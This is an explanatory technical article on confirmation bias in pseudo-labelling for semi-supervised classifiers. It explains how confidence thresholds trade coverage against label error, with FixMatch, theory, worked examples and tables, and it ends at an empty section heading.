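# Confirmation bias in pseudo-labelling: how confidence thresholds trade label coverage against label error

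## Pseudo-labels, confidence and confirmation bias

Pseudo-labelling trains a classifier when only a few of the training examples have labels. The model learns from the labelled examples, predicts a class for each unlabelled one, and then trains on those predictions as if they were true labels. Some of the predictions are wrong, and a model that trains on its own mistakes tends to become more confident in them, which researchers call confirmation bias. The usual safeguard is to train on a prediction only if the model's confidence in it reaches a threshold, τ.

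### Learning from unlabelled data

Pseudo-labelling is a form of semi-supervised learning, which combines a small labelled dataset with a large unlabelled one. This is useful when data is easier to collect than to label. For example, a hospital may have thousands of scans but only enough of a doctor's time to label a few hundred.

Unlabelled examples can help only if the way the inputs cluster is related to their classes. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, give the standard smoothness assumption, which is that two examples in the same dense region of the input space should belong to the same class. If that holds, the boundary between classes should run through sparse regions, and unlabelled examples show where those regions are. The assumption sometimes fails, and Hirose, Irobe and Kanamori (2026), in *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk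 Rewrite*, warn that unlabelled data can then make a classifier less accurate than one trained on the labelled examples alone.

The classifiers discussed here output a probability for each class. Given a picture of an animal, a classifier might assign 0.70 to cat, 0.20 to dog and 0.10 to fox. Its confidence is the largest of these probabilities, 0.70. A confidence of 0.70 does not guarantee that such predictions are correct 70% of the time. This match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration, and it has to be checked separately.

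Training consists of adjusting the model's parameters to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy between a target distribution *p* and the model's output *q*:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log q_k$$

where *k* runs over the classes. When the target puts all its weight on one class, the sum shrinks to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that class. For the animal above, the loss is 0.36 if the target is cat and 2.30 if it is fox. The formula takes no account of where the target came from, so a wrong pseudo-label counts for as much as a correct label from an expert.

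A hard pseudo-label records a single class, here cat, and discards the model's uncertainty. A soft pseudo-label keeps all three probabilities as the target. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) covers both by defining a pseudo-label as any vector of class probabilities that comes from a predictive model and was not given as part of the learning problem.

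### From self-training to confirmation bias

The idea is decades older than deep learning. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown pattern occurring at random times. When a teacher supplies the right answers, the machine converges to the optimal detector. An "untaught" version, which learns from its own output instead, does not converge to the optimum, although Scudder concluded that in any practical case it performs almost as well.

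Later researchers developed the scheme into a general procedure called self-training. As Amini and colleagues describe it, a classifier trained on the labelled data assigns pseudo-labels to part of the unlabelled data, those examples join the training set, and a new classifier trains on the enlarged set. The cycle repeats until no unlabelled examples remain or none qualify. Each round takes only part of the data because, if the first classifier labelled everything at once, the next would simply learn to reproduce it. The common selection rule takes the examples on which the classifier is most confident, on the assumption that most mistakes lie close to the decision boundary. Hirose and colleagues credit the use of fixed confidence thresholds to David Yarowsky's 1995 work.

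*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) applied the idea to deep neural networks. At every weight update, the method treats the most probable class for each unlabelled example as its true label. The loss on these examples is multiplied by a coefficient that starts at zero and rises slowly, so that early guesses do little damage. With 100 labelled images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the pseudo-labels cut the test error from 21.89% to 16.15%.

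Later papers sometimes cite Lee for thresholded pseudo-labelling, but Lee's formula has no threshold and uses every unlabelled example. Its success is slightly at odds with the warning about a classifier reproducing itself. It probably worked because Lee's labels change during training, whereas the one-round version fixes them at the start. Lee attributes the gain to hard pseudo-labels pushing the model towards near-certain outputs on unlabelled data, which favours a boundary through sparse regions. Incorrect labels push the model towards certainty just as strongly as correct ones.

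*Mean teachers are better role models* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017) was an early paper to use the phrase "confirmation bias" for this hazard, although its method, Mean Teacher, uses neither hard labels nor a threshold. A student network learns to match the soft predictions of a teacher network, whose weights are a running average of the student's own. Tarvainen and Valpola first considered the simpler case in which one model is both teacher and student. They noted that its targets may well be incorrect, and that if training gives those targets too much weight, the model stops learning anything new. They called this confirmation bias and proposed the averaged teacher as a source of better targets.

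*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) applied the term "confirmation bias" directly to pseudo-labels and defined it as overfitting to the incorrect ones. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes it similarly, as incorrect pseudo-labels reinforcing a model's existing mistakes.

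Psychologists use "confirmation bias" to mean something different. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) reviews the evidence that people seek and interpret information in ways that favour what they already believe, usually without noticing and whether or not they have a stake in the question. In pseudo-labelling, a classifier is trained on its own earlier predictions as if they were correct, and it does not seek out evidence or explain it away. In both cases an earlier conclusion shapes the later evidence, but the comparison should not go much further.

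### One training step of FixMatch

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combined thresholded pseudo-labels with consistency regularisation, which trains a model to give similar predictions for altered versions of the same image. The method is simple, and many later methods modify it.

A training step uses a batch of 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images. The model first predicts class probabilities for a weakly augmented version of each unlabelled image, made with a random horizontal flip and a shift of up to an eighth of its width or height. If the largest probability reaches the threshold τ, which Sohn and colleagues set at 0.95 in most of their experiments, the top class becomes a hard pseudo-label. Otherwise, the image contributes nothing to this step, though it may qualify in a later one. The model then trains to predict the pseudo-label from a strongly augmented version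 of each accepted image, with heavy distortions and a patch blanked out.

The loss has a labelled and an unlabelled part, $\ell = \ell_s + \lambda_u \ell_u$, where

$$\ell_s = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H\big(p_b,\; p_m(y \mid \alpha(x_b))\big)$$

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big(\max(q_b) \ge \tau\big)\; H\big(\hat{q}_b,\; p_m(y \mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

The symbols are:

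- $B$ is the number of labelled images in the batch (64), and $\mu$ is the number of unlabelled images per labelled one (7).
- $x_b$ is a labelled image, $p_b$ its true label, and $u_b$ an unlabelled image.
- $\alpha(\cdot)$ is weak augmentation and $\mathcal{A}(\cdot)$ strong augmentation.
- $p_m(y \mid \cdot)$ is the model's probability distribution over the classes $y$ for a given input.
- $q_b = p_m(y \mid \alpha(u_b))$ is the prediction on the weakly augmented image, $\max(q_b)$ its confidence, and $\hat{q}_b$ the hard pseudo-label.
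- $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not.
- $H$ is the cross-entropy defined above.
- $\lambda_u$ is the weight of the unlabelled loss (1).

Suppose the model gives an unlabelled image a 0.97 probability of being a cat, which passes the threshold τ = 0.95. If it gives the strongly augmented version only a 0.60 probability of being a cat, the image adds a cross-entropy of 0.51 to the sum, and training raises that probability. An image whose most likely class has a probability of 0.90 adds zero because it falls below the threshold.

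The unlabelled loss is an average over all $\mu B$ images in the unlabelled batch, with rejected images counted as zero. When few images pass the threshold, the unlabelled data therefore have little influence. Sohn and colleagues suggest that this is why FixMatch does not need a gradually rising weight like Lee's, since few predictions reach the threshold early in training.

FixMatch needs weak augmentation to produce its pseudo-labels and strong augmentation for the predictions trained to match them. In tests with 250 labels on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12% when both steps used weak augmentation. When both used strong augmentation, training diverged early. Standard FixMatch reached an average error of 5.07% with 250 labels, compared with 41.92% for a model trained on the labelled images alone with the same strong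 augmentation.

FixMatch is now an old method, but researchers still use it as a baseline. It is one of five methods that Jiang and colleagues try to improve with their own add-on. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, plain FixMatch has an error of 31.55% with 200 labels, while FreeMatch, a successor whose threshold adapts during training, has an error of 21.44%. On TissueMNIST, a medical image dataset, FixMatch has a slightly lower error than FreeMatch with 100 labels, 55.14% against 57.38%, but with only three runs each, such a small gap is weak evidence that FixMatch is better there.

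### Coverage and label error

Two quantities describe what a threshold does. Take *N* unlabelled examples, and let $c_i$ be the model's confidence on example *i*, $\hat{y}_i$ its pseudo-label and $y_i$ its true class. Then

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(c_i \ge \tau)$$

$$\text{label error}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(c_i \ge \tau)\,\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i \ne y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(c_i \ge \tau)}$$

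Coverage is the share of unlabelled examples whose confidence passes the threshold, and label error is the share of those examples whose pseudo-labels are wrong. Sohn and colleagues call these "mask rate" and "impurity". Their text describes the mask rate as the number of examples masked out, but their formula gives the share kept.

Here are ten invented predictions, in order of confidence:

| Image | Pseudo-label | Confidence | True class | At τ = 0.95 | At τ = 0.70 |
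|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.99 | cat | accepted | accepted |
| 2 | dog | 0.99 | dog | accepted | accepted |
| 3 | dog | 0.98 | dog | accepted | accepted |
| 4 | dog | 0.97 | fox | accepted, wrong | accepted, wrong |
| 5 | cat | 0.96 | cat | accepted | accepted |
| 6 | cat | 0.91 | cat | rejected | accepted |
| 7 | fox | 0.84 | fox | rejected | accepted |
| 8 | cat | 0.78 | dog | rejected | accepted, wrong |
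| 9 | dog | 0.73 | fox | rejected | accepted, wrong |
| 10 | fox | 0.52 | fox | rejected | rejected |

At τ = 0.95 the model trains on five of the ten images, so coverage is 50%. One of the five labels is wrong, so label error is 20%. At τ = 0.70 the model trains on nine images, three of them wrongly labelled, which raises coverage to 90% and label error to 33%. The 33% average understates the error among the added labels, since two of the four are wrong. But the lower threshold also adds the only correctly labelled fox, because the one fox accepted at 0.95 is labelled as a dog.

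Lowering the threshold gives the model more examples to train on, but usually a larger share of them have wrong labels. Raising it removes many of those errors but also discards useful examples, especially those near class boundaries, which Jiang and colleagues consider important for learning where the boundaries lie.

Someone training on real unlabelled data can measure coverage but not label error, which requires the true classes. Researchers can report label error only because they use fully labelled benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 and hide most of the labels from the model. Theory also offers little help in choosing τ. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) calls the theoretical justification for confidence thresholds heuristic, even though they work in practice. Estimates of label error based on the model's confidences can be far too low. In the table, the nine predictions accepted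 at 0.70 have an average confidence of 0.91, which implies a label error of about 9%, but the true figure is 33%.

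## How training on wrong pseudo-labels reinforces them

Coverage and label error describe the accepted pseudo-labels at one point in training. Training on those labels changes the model, which then produces the next set. A wrong label can therefore lead to more wrong labels, although training on similar examples with correct labels sometimes corrects it.

### What one wrong label does

A classifier first computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

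$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the pseudo-label is class *c*, the cross-entropy is $-\log p_c$, which equals $-z_c + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \hat{y}_k$$

where $\hat{y}_k$ is 1 for class *c* and 0 for every other class. Gradient descent moves the logits in the opposite direction. A step of size η therefore adds $\eta(1-p_c)$ to the logit of the pseudo-label's class and subtracts $\eta p_k$ from each of the others. A hard pseudo-label is by definition the class that already leads, so the step always extends its lead, whether or not it is the right class.

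Suppose an image shows a dog, but the model gives it probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for fox, so the pseudo-label is cat. One gradient step with η = 1 changes the logits by +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, and the probabilities become about 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14. A step on the true label would have given about 0.28, 0.56 and 0.15, making dog the top prediction. If the model keeps training on its own label, its confidence in cat reaches 0.89 after five steps and passes 0.95, the usual FixMatch threshold, after thirteen. The steps get smaller as the confidence rises, but each one still raises the logit for cat and lowers the other two.

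Soft pseudo-labels create less of this pressure. If the target is the model's own current output, the gradient is $p - p = 0$, and the example has no effect. But the soft label usually comes from an earlier version of the model or another view of the image, so the gradient is not exactly zero.

Feedback can also arise by chance. Wang, Yin and Li (2024), in *Towards the Mitigation of Confirmation Bias in Semi-supervised Learning*, simulated a two-class model that draws labels at random from its own predicted probabilities and then trains on them. The average change to the model is zero, but each batch differs slightly from the average, and nothing pulls the model back towards the true class shares of 50% each. The model was more likely to drift away from those shares when the batches were small or when it started out biased. The simulation has no labelled data, which would provide some correction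 in real training.

The loss on unlabelled data can fall without the pseudo-labels improving. Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, prove that a model can bring its pseudo-label loss arbitrarily close to zero by multiplying its logits by ever larger numbers. In the example above, multiplying them by ten raises the confidence in cat from 0.50 to 0.99 and cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.006, but the prediction is still wrong. The higher confidence also takes the image past the threshold, so coverage rises although the model has learned nothing. The labelled examples do not prevent this once the model classifies them all correctly, because larger logits reduce their loss too. Oymak and Gulcu therefore stress regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

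### How similar examples can correct it

The calculation so far assumes that a training step on one image changes only that image's logits. But the network uses the same parameters for every image, so the step also changes its predictions for similar images.

Suppose ten images are so alike that the network gives them all the same probabilities, and an earlier model labelled seven of them cat and three dog. The gradient on the cat logit, averaged over the ten images, is $p_{\text{cat}} - 0.7$, so training settles at a cat probability of 0.7 and the network predicts cat for all ten. This corrects three wrong labels if the animals are cats, but overrules three correct ones if they are dogs. When the network next labels the images, it labels all ten cat, and further training pushes the probability towards 1.

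Whether training reinforces a wrong pseudo-label depends on whether most of the similar accepted examples are also wrong, which the overall label error does not measure. The invented table in the previous section contains four foxes. At τ = 0.95, the model accepts only one of them, with the wrong label. At τ = 0.70, it accepts two with wrong labels and one with the correct label. Accepting all four gives two wrong labels and two correct ones. A high threshold can therefore exclude the examples that would have corrected an error, though a low one may not admit enough of them.

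A large network can also memorise each label separately, and then the majority has no influence. Consistency regularisation makes memorisation harder because it requires similar predictions for altered versions of an input.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turn this idea into a theorem. In their setting, an existing classifier labels all the unlabelled data once, without a threshold. A new classifier then minimises a weighted sum of two quantities: how often it disagrees with the pseudo-labels, and how often its prediction changes when an input is slightly altered. Two inputs count as neighbours if slight alterations can turn them into the same input. The theorem makes three assumptions:

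- **Starting accuracy:** The first classifier mislabels less than a third of the examples in every class.
- **Expansion:** Any small group of examples within a class has a much larger neighbourhood in that class. If the group *V* makes up a share $P_i(V)$ of class *i*, its neighbourhood makes up at least *c* times that share, or the whole class, with *c* greater than 3.
- **Separation:** Slight alterations rarely carry an example into another class. The share of examples for which they can is at most μ.

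The error of the new classifier is then at most

$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}_{\text{pl}} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where $\text{Err}_{\text{pl}}$ is the error of the first classifier, and *c* is the expansion factor or one divided by the first classifier's error on its worst class, whichever is smaller.

With *c* = 6, a pseudo-label error of 10% and μ = 0.1%, the bound is about 4.2%. If μ rises to 2.5%, the bound equals the pseudo-label error of 10% and no longer guarantees any improvement. At *c* = 3, the bound is 10% even if the classes are perfectly separated (μ = 0).

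The proof compares the loss from keeping errors with the loss from correcting them. Suppose the new classifier repeats the old mistakes on a large group of examples. By expansion, the group has even more neighbours with correct pseudo-labels. To stay consistent, the classifier would have to get those neighbours wrong too. It would then contradict more correct pseudo-labels than it matches wrong ones, so correcting the group gives a lower total loss.

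Wei and colleagues tested this with images from a generative model in ten broad classes, such as dogs, birds and trucks. Their first classifier had an accuracy of 93.74%. The neighbourhood of the roughly 6% of images it misclassified covered about 20% of the images, just over three times as much. After self-training with consistency regularisation on 10,000 more images per class, accuracy rose to 95.69%. Self-training was more likely to correct a mislabelled image if the image lay close to a correctly labelled neighbour, as the theory predicts. This is fairly good evidence for the mechanism. However, the theorem requires expansion for every small group in every class, and the experiment measured it only for the mistakes as a whole.

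Keeping the first classifier's labels fixed also matters. Wei and colleagues ran six further tests in which a classifier trained on one dataset had to label images from another, such as real traffic signs after training on synthetic ones. Training a new classifier on fixed pseudo-labels raised accuracy in all six, by 2.5 to 7.9 percentage points. These gains are larger than the warning about a classifier merely reproducing itself would suggest.

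They also tried minimising the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's predictions, which works much like training on pseudo-labels that change at every step. Accuracy fell below that of the original classifier in five of the six tests, and on the traffic signs it dropped from 77.8% to 42.8%. Most of these figures come from single runs, but the falls are large. The new model's predictions can differ from fixed labels, but constantly updated labels change with the predictions, including the mistaken ones.

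### When the assumptions fail

The expansion assumption is hard to check on a real dataset, because it concerns every image the source could produce, and the images in a training set are usually too far apart to be neighbours. The theorem also describes the classifier that minimises the objective, which ordinary training may not find.

Oymak and Gulcu give a simple case in which self-training achieves nothing. They consider a linear classifier with unlimited unlabelled data from two classes that together form a single bell-shaped cloud, with no sparse region between them. Training on pseudo-labels with a squared-error loss then leaves the classifier's boundary unchanged at every threshold τ. Raising τ removes the examples near the boundary, but the remaining ones contain no information about where it should be.

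They prove that self-training can greatly improve the boundary when there is a gap between the classes. Regularisation can also help without a gap, because in their model the data spread out further in the direction that separates the classes. In a real dataset, the widest gap may instead be between groups irrelevant to the task, such as daytime and night-time photographs. Self-training may then find well-separated groups that do not match the classes.

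In the same paper's simulations with two Gaussian clusters, three rounds of self-training, each on new unlabelled examples, gave noticeably better accuracy than twenty rounds on one fixed set. Oymak and Gulcu attribute this to confirmation bias, since the repeated rounds settle on a poor solution that new examples would disturb. The comparison is somewhat uneven because three new batches contain three times as much data.

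It is harder to say how accurate the first classifier must be. In *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021) study two equally common round clusters, one per class. They prove that if a linear classifier's initial error is below a certain constant, self-training on enough unlabelled data brings its error as close as desired to the lowest possible. For Gaussian clusters and the standard logistic loss, this constant is at most about 0.08%, an error no classifier can achieve unless the cluster centres are more than six standard deviations apart. This is only a sufficient condition, and self-training often succeeds when the first classifier is much less accurate.

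Overlapping classes cause trouble in experiments too. Gilhuber, Hvingelby and colleagues (2023), in *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning*, built a training set in which 95% of the images were ambiguous handwritten digits and tested the resulting models on ordinary ones. With up to 200 labels, more than 40% of the pseudo-labels that passed FixMatch's threshold were wrong. The table gives average accuracy over five runs:

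| Method | 50 labels | 250 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 48.6% | 82.3% |
| Pseudo-labelling at τ = 0.95 | 39.6% | 75.9% |
| FixMatch | 38.1% | 71.3% |

The unlabelled images only made the classifier worse. Some of the 40% is due to ambiguous images, in which even a person could not be certain of the digit. But accuracy was measured on ordinary digits, so the classifier's performance did decline.

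When Gilhuber and colleagues spread the 250 labels evenly across the different kinds of images, FixMatch reached 78.2%. It fell to 62.1% when they labelled the images the model was least certain about, probably because these were often the most ambiguous.

Low label error does not guarantee high accuracy either. In another of their datasets, most images in each class were near-copies of one another. FixMatch's accepted labels were correct more often than on ordinary digits, but its accuracy was lower. The model kept training on images like those it could already classify and got few examples of the rarer forms. Even so, the pseudo-labels were well worth using, since FixMatch reached 85.1% accuracy with 250 labels, against 67.8% without unlabelled data.

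### Reducing the bias without a threshold

Later papers often cite Arazo and colleagues for confirmation bias in pseudo-labelling. Their experiment is useful here because it used no confidence threshold, so every unlabelled image contributed to training regardless of how confident the model was in the predicted label.

In the CIFAR experiments, a network first trained on only the labelled images for ten epochs, or passes through the data. It then trained on all the images for 400 epochs, using soft pseudo-labels that it replaced after each epoch. One extra term in the loss discouraged the network from putting every image in the same class, and a second encouraged it to favour a single class for each image. The second term strengthens whichever class already has the highest probability, so soft labels did not remove the feedback.

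To follow the bias, Arazo and colleagues measured how certain the network was about the images it got wrong. Let $M_t$ be the number of wrong predictions in epoch *t*, *C* the number of classes, and $p_{m,k}$ the probability of class *k* for the *m*-th of these images. The measure is

$$r_t = -\frac{1}{M_t}\sum_{m=1}^{M_t}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log p_{m,k}$$

With ten classes, $r_t$ is 2.30 if the network spreads its probability evenly over the classes for every wrong prediction, and about 4.15 if it gives 0.91 to one class and 0.01 to each of the others. A rising $r_t$ therefore means that the network's wrong predictions are becoming more confident, as happened under plain pseudo-labelling. Calculating $r_t$, like calculating label error, requires the true labels.

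One of the two remedies they tested was mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels in the same random proportion. For example, an image made of 70% of one picture and 30% of another might get a target of 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. This may help because the gradient's push on the cat logit is proportional to $0.7 - p_{\text{cat}}$, so it reverses once the network's probability for cat exceeds 0.7, whereas with a hard label on an unmixed image it never reverses.

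The second remedy is a quota of labelled images in each batch. With 500 labels and batches of 100, an average batch contains only about one labelled image, and the pseudo-labels dominate the loss. A quota of at least 16 labelled images gives the correct labels far more weight. The validation errors were:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
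| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.44% | 11.40% | 48.54% |
| Labelled quota of 16 | 35.08% | 10.90% | 46.60% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% | 41.80% |
| Mixup and quota | 13.68% | 6.90% | 38.78% |

The remedies matter most when labels are scarce. With 500 labels on CIFAR-10, mixup and the quota together cut the error by almost three-quarters. With 4,000 labels, mixup accounts for most of the reduction and the quota adds little. Raising the quota to 64 with mixup increased the 500-label error to 19.40%, so a larger quota is not always better.

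Both remedies lowered $r_t$, which partly supports the confirmation-bias explanation. However, mixup tends to make a network less confident in all its predictions, including the correct ones. And with 500 labels, adding the quota to mixup reduced $r_t$ only slightly while more than halving the error. The quota probably helps mainly by giving the network more correct labels to learn from, which improves the pseudo-labels.

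The results also depend on the network. With 500 labels, the same combination gave an error of 29.50% on a different architecture, Wide ResNet-28-2. This network learned the wrong pseudo-labels and failed to learn some of the correct labels. Light dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the error to 14.14%, and colour distortion brought it down to 10.94%. Stronger dropout without colour distortion gave an error of 30.56%.

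In the final tests with 500 labels, the original network with all these additions had an average error of 8.80%, compared with 43.64% when trained only on the labelled images with ordinary cross-entropy. At 43.64%, the supervised model must have misclassified more than a third of at least one class, which would break Wei and colleagues' assumption about starting accuracy. Self-training still worked, so the assumption is stricter than it needs to be in practice.

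This does not make thresholds unnecessary. With 250 labels, Arazo and colleagues' method had an error rate of 24.81% on Wide ResNet-28-2, while FixMatch later reached 5.07% on the same type of network. FixMatch uses both a threshold and strong augmentation, so the comparison does not isolate the threshold's contribution.

### Why a threshold alone may not stop the feedback

Sohn and colleagues also tested ordinary thresholded pseudo-labelling, which lacks FixMatch's switch from weak augmentation for labelling to strong augmentation for training. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, its error was 49.78%, about ten times that of FixMatch. The two methods' losses on unlabelled data have the same form apart from the augmentation, so a threshold evidently gives little protection against wrong labels when the model trains on nearly the same view that produced them.

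The collapse of FixMatch with weak augmentation in both views supports the same conclusion. Accuracy peaked early, then fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing. With two weak views, the prediction that training adjusts is almost the same as the one that supplied the label. Training then behaves much like the calculation at the start of this section, where every step increases the leading class's advantage.

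Strong augmentation breaks this loop. Suppose the model is 97% confident that a weakly augmented image shows a cat, but gives cat only 0.40 after heavy distortion. The gradient on the cat logit is then −0.60 instead of −0.03, so the model can still learn from the example. If the label is wrong, the distorted image may also resemble correctly labelled images of the true class, whose gradients counteract the error. In Wei and colleagues' terms, stronger augmentation enlarges each neighbourhood and so raises *c*. Distortions that make one class look like another also raise μ, which limits how strong the augmentation can usefully be.

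The model also overfitted its pseudo-labels when the labelling view had no augmentation. The type of distortion mattered less. Removing either the blanked-out patch or the other strong distortions increased the error from 4.84% to 6.15%. All these augmentation tests used a single set of 250 labelled images. Confirmation bias is a likely explanation for the collapse, but Sohn and colleagues did not measure it directly or report the label error during the collapse.

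An early peak followed by a decline can also occur when training starts from a much stronger model. Tarubinga (2026), in *CW-BASS v2*, trained a network to assign a class to every pixel of an image, starting from DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels. One version used an adaptive threshold that fell to about 0.3, so it accepted nearly every pixel. Its score peaked early and then declined, which Tarubinga attributes partly to confirmation bias. Another version prevented the threshold from falling that far by setting a lower limit tied to the model's average confidence. It still scored only 82.32 on a standard measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, compared with 87.40 for a strict threshold. Practitioners with enough labels to set some aside can watch for such a peak on the held-out examples, though with only a few dozen labels the estimate would be very noisy.

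Language models can collapse in a similar way when they are trained by reinforcement learning on answers they have labelled themselves. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong pseudo-labels as the main cause. On a limited budget, it worked best to correct the errors for which the true label would change the training signal most. Training still collapsed when the same budget was spent on errors chosen in other ways, so the damage depends on more than the number of wrong labels.

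## Setting one fixed threshold

Many people who use pseudo-labels choose one threshold before training, usually FixMatch's 0.95, and never change it. Researchers disagree about how much the choice matters. Sohn and colleagues found that low thresholds make the final classifier worse, whereas Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MTSSL*, found that very different thresholds can give almost identical accuracy. We start with a case simple enough to calculate exactly.

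### A model with two classes

Suppose each example is a single number *x*. Half the examples belong to class A, whose values are normally distributed with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The other half belong to class B, which has mean 1 and the same standard deviation. The best possible classifier predicts B when *x* is positive and A when it is negative. It still gets 15.9% of examples wrong because the classes overlap.

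By Bayes' rule, the probability that an example belongs to class B is

$$P(B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

A classifier that outputs this probability is calibrated. Its confidence depends only on the distance of *x* from zero, and it reaches τ when that distance is at least

$$t = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

At τ = 0.95, *t* is about 1.47, so the classifier discards every example between −1.47 and 1.47.

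Now take an example from class B. The classifier accepts it with the correct label if *x* is at least *t*, and with the wrong label if *x* is at most −*t*. Let Φ(*z*) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The two events then have probabilities Φ(1 − *t*) and Φ(−1 − *t*). Class A gives the same values by symmetry, so

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \Phi(1-t) + \Phi(-1-t)$$

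$$\text{label error}(\tau) = \frac{\Phi(-1-t)}{\Phi(1-t)+\Phi(-1-t)}$$

| τ | Coverage | Label error | Correct labels per 1,000 examples | Wrong labels per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 15.9% | 841 | 159 |
| 0.60 | 90.2% | 12.7% | 787 | 115 |
| 0.70 | 79.5% | 9.7% | 718 | 77 |
| 0.80 | 66.6% | 6.8% | 621 | 45 |
| 0.90 | 47.9% | 3.7% | 461 | 18 |
| 0.95 | 32.5% | 2.1% | 318 | 7 |
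| 0.99 | 9.8% | 0.5% | 97 | 0.5 |

Label error is well below 1 − τ in every row, because most accepted examples have a confidence above the threshold. Labels at the threshold are wrong with probability 1 − τ, and these are the ones a slightly lower threshold would add. Lowering τ from 0.95 to 0.80 adds 341 labels per 1,000 examples, of which 11% are wrong. Lowering it again to 0.50 adds another 334, but 34% of those are wrong.

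In *FreeMatch*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) give a more general version, in which the classes can have any means and spreads and a parameter β replaces the 2 in the exponent. A larger β makes the model more confident at the same distance from the boundary. In the example above, β = 2 gives a calibrated classifier. At τ = 0.95, an undertrained model with β = 1 would accept only 2.6% of the examples, and an overconfident one with β = 4 would accept 65%. All three models predict the same class for every example, but the same threshold accepts different shares of the examples because the models differ in confidence. Wang and colleagues conclude that the threshold should rise as the model becomes more confident.

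Liu and colleagues use the same two-class model, but their formulas for the numbers of correct and wrong labels leave out the share of examples in each class. With *n* examples and τ = 0.5, the two numbers total 2*n* instead of *n*. Multiplying each term by one half, as Wang and colleagues do, corrects this. The mistake does not affect the conclusion that both numbers fall as τ rises.

When the classes are further apart, most examples have a confidence close to 1, so nearly the same examples pass a wide range of thresholds. If the means are 4 apart instead of 2, a calibrated classifier covers 90% of examples at τ = 0.95 and 96% at τ = 0.80, with label errors of 0.3% and 1.0% respectively.

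### From labels to a new classifier

The best threshold depends on how much wrong labels and missing labels each harm the next classifier, which these figures do not measure. Oymak and Gulcu calculate this for a linear classifier and two round Gaussian classes in many dimensions. The class centres lie at **μ** and −**μ**, where **μ** has length 1, and σ is the standard deviation around each centre.

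The old classifier is a direction in this space, and α is its correlation with **μ**. It accepts an example if the example lies at least Γ from the boundary, so Γ plays the role of τ. The new classifier is the average of the accepted examples, after reversing the sign of those with a negative pseudo-label. If θ is the angle between this average and **μ**, then with very many dimensions

$$\cot\theta = \frac{1 - 2\nu + \sigma\alpha\Lambda}{\sigma\sqrt{(1-\alpha^2)\Lambda^2 + \dfrac{1}{\bar{u}\rho}}}$$

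Here ρ is coverage, ν is label error and $\bar{u}$ is the number of unlabelled examples per dimension. A larger cotangent means a better classifier.

Label error enters through 1 − 2ν, because each wrong label cancels a correct one. Coverage enters through $1/(\bar{u}\rho)$, the noise from averaging a limited number of examples. This term shrinks with more unlabelled data, so low coverage does less harm in a large dataset.

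The remaining quantity, Λ, measures how strongly the selection pulls the new classifier towards the old one. It increases with Γ, because a strict threshold keeps the examples that lie furthest along the old classifier's direction. A high threshold therefore removes wrong labels but makes the new classifier more like the old one, which is a form of confirmation bias.

The next table applies the formula to one of Oymak and Gulcu's examples, with σ = 0.75 and one labelled example for every 20 dimensions. The classifier trained on the labelled examples alone is 64.8% accurate.

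| Γ | Coverage | Label error | Accuracy, $\bar{u}$ = 1 | Accuracy, $\bar{u}$ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35.2% | 72.3% | 78.3% |
| 0.5 | 53.5% | 27.6% | 73.3% | 78.5% |
| 1.0 | 21.4% | 20.2% | 71.5% | 77.5% |
| 1.5 | 6.1% | 14.1% | 66.9% | 74.7% |

Raising the threshold Γ from 0 to 0.5 discards almost half the examples, yet accuracy rises by only 1.0 point with the smaller dataset and 0.2 points with the larger one. Having fewer labels nearly cancels the benefit of cleaner ones. Accuracy falls sharply only when the threshold is so strict that few examples remain.

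This is only one round of training with a linear classifier. Low thresholds may do more damage in a deep network, which can memorise wrong labels and updates its pseudo-labels at every step.

### The FixMatch experiment

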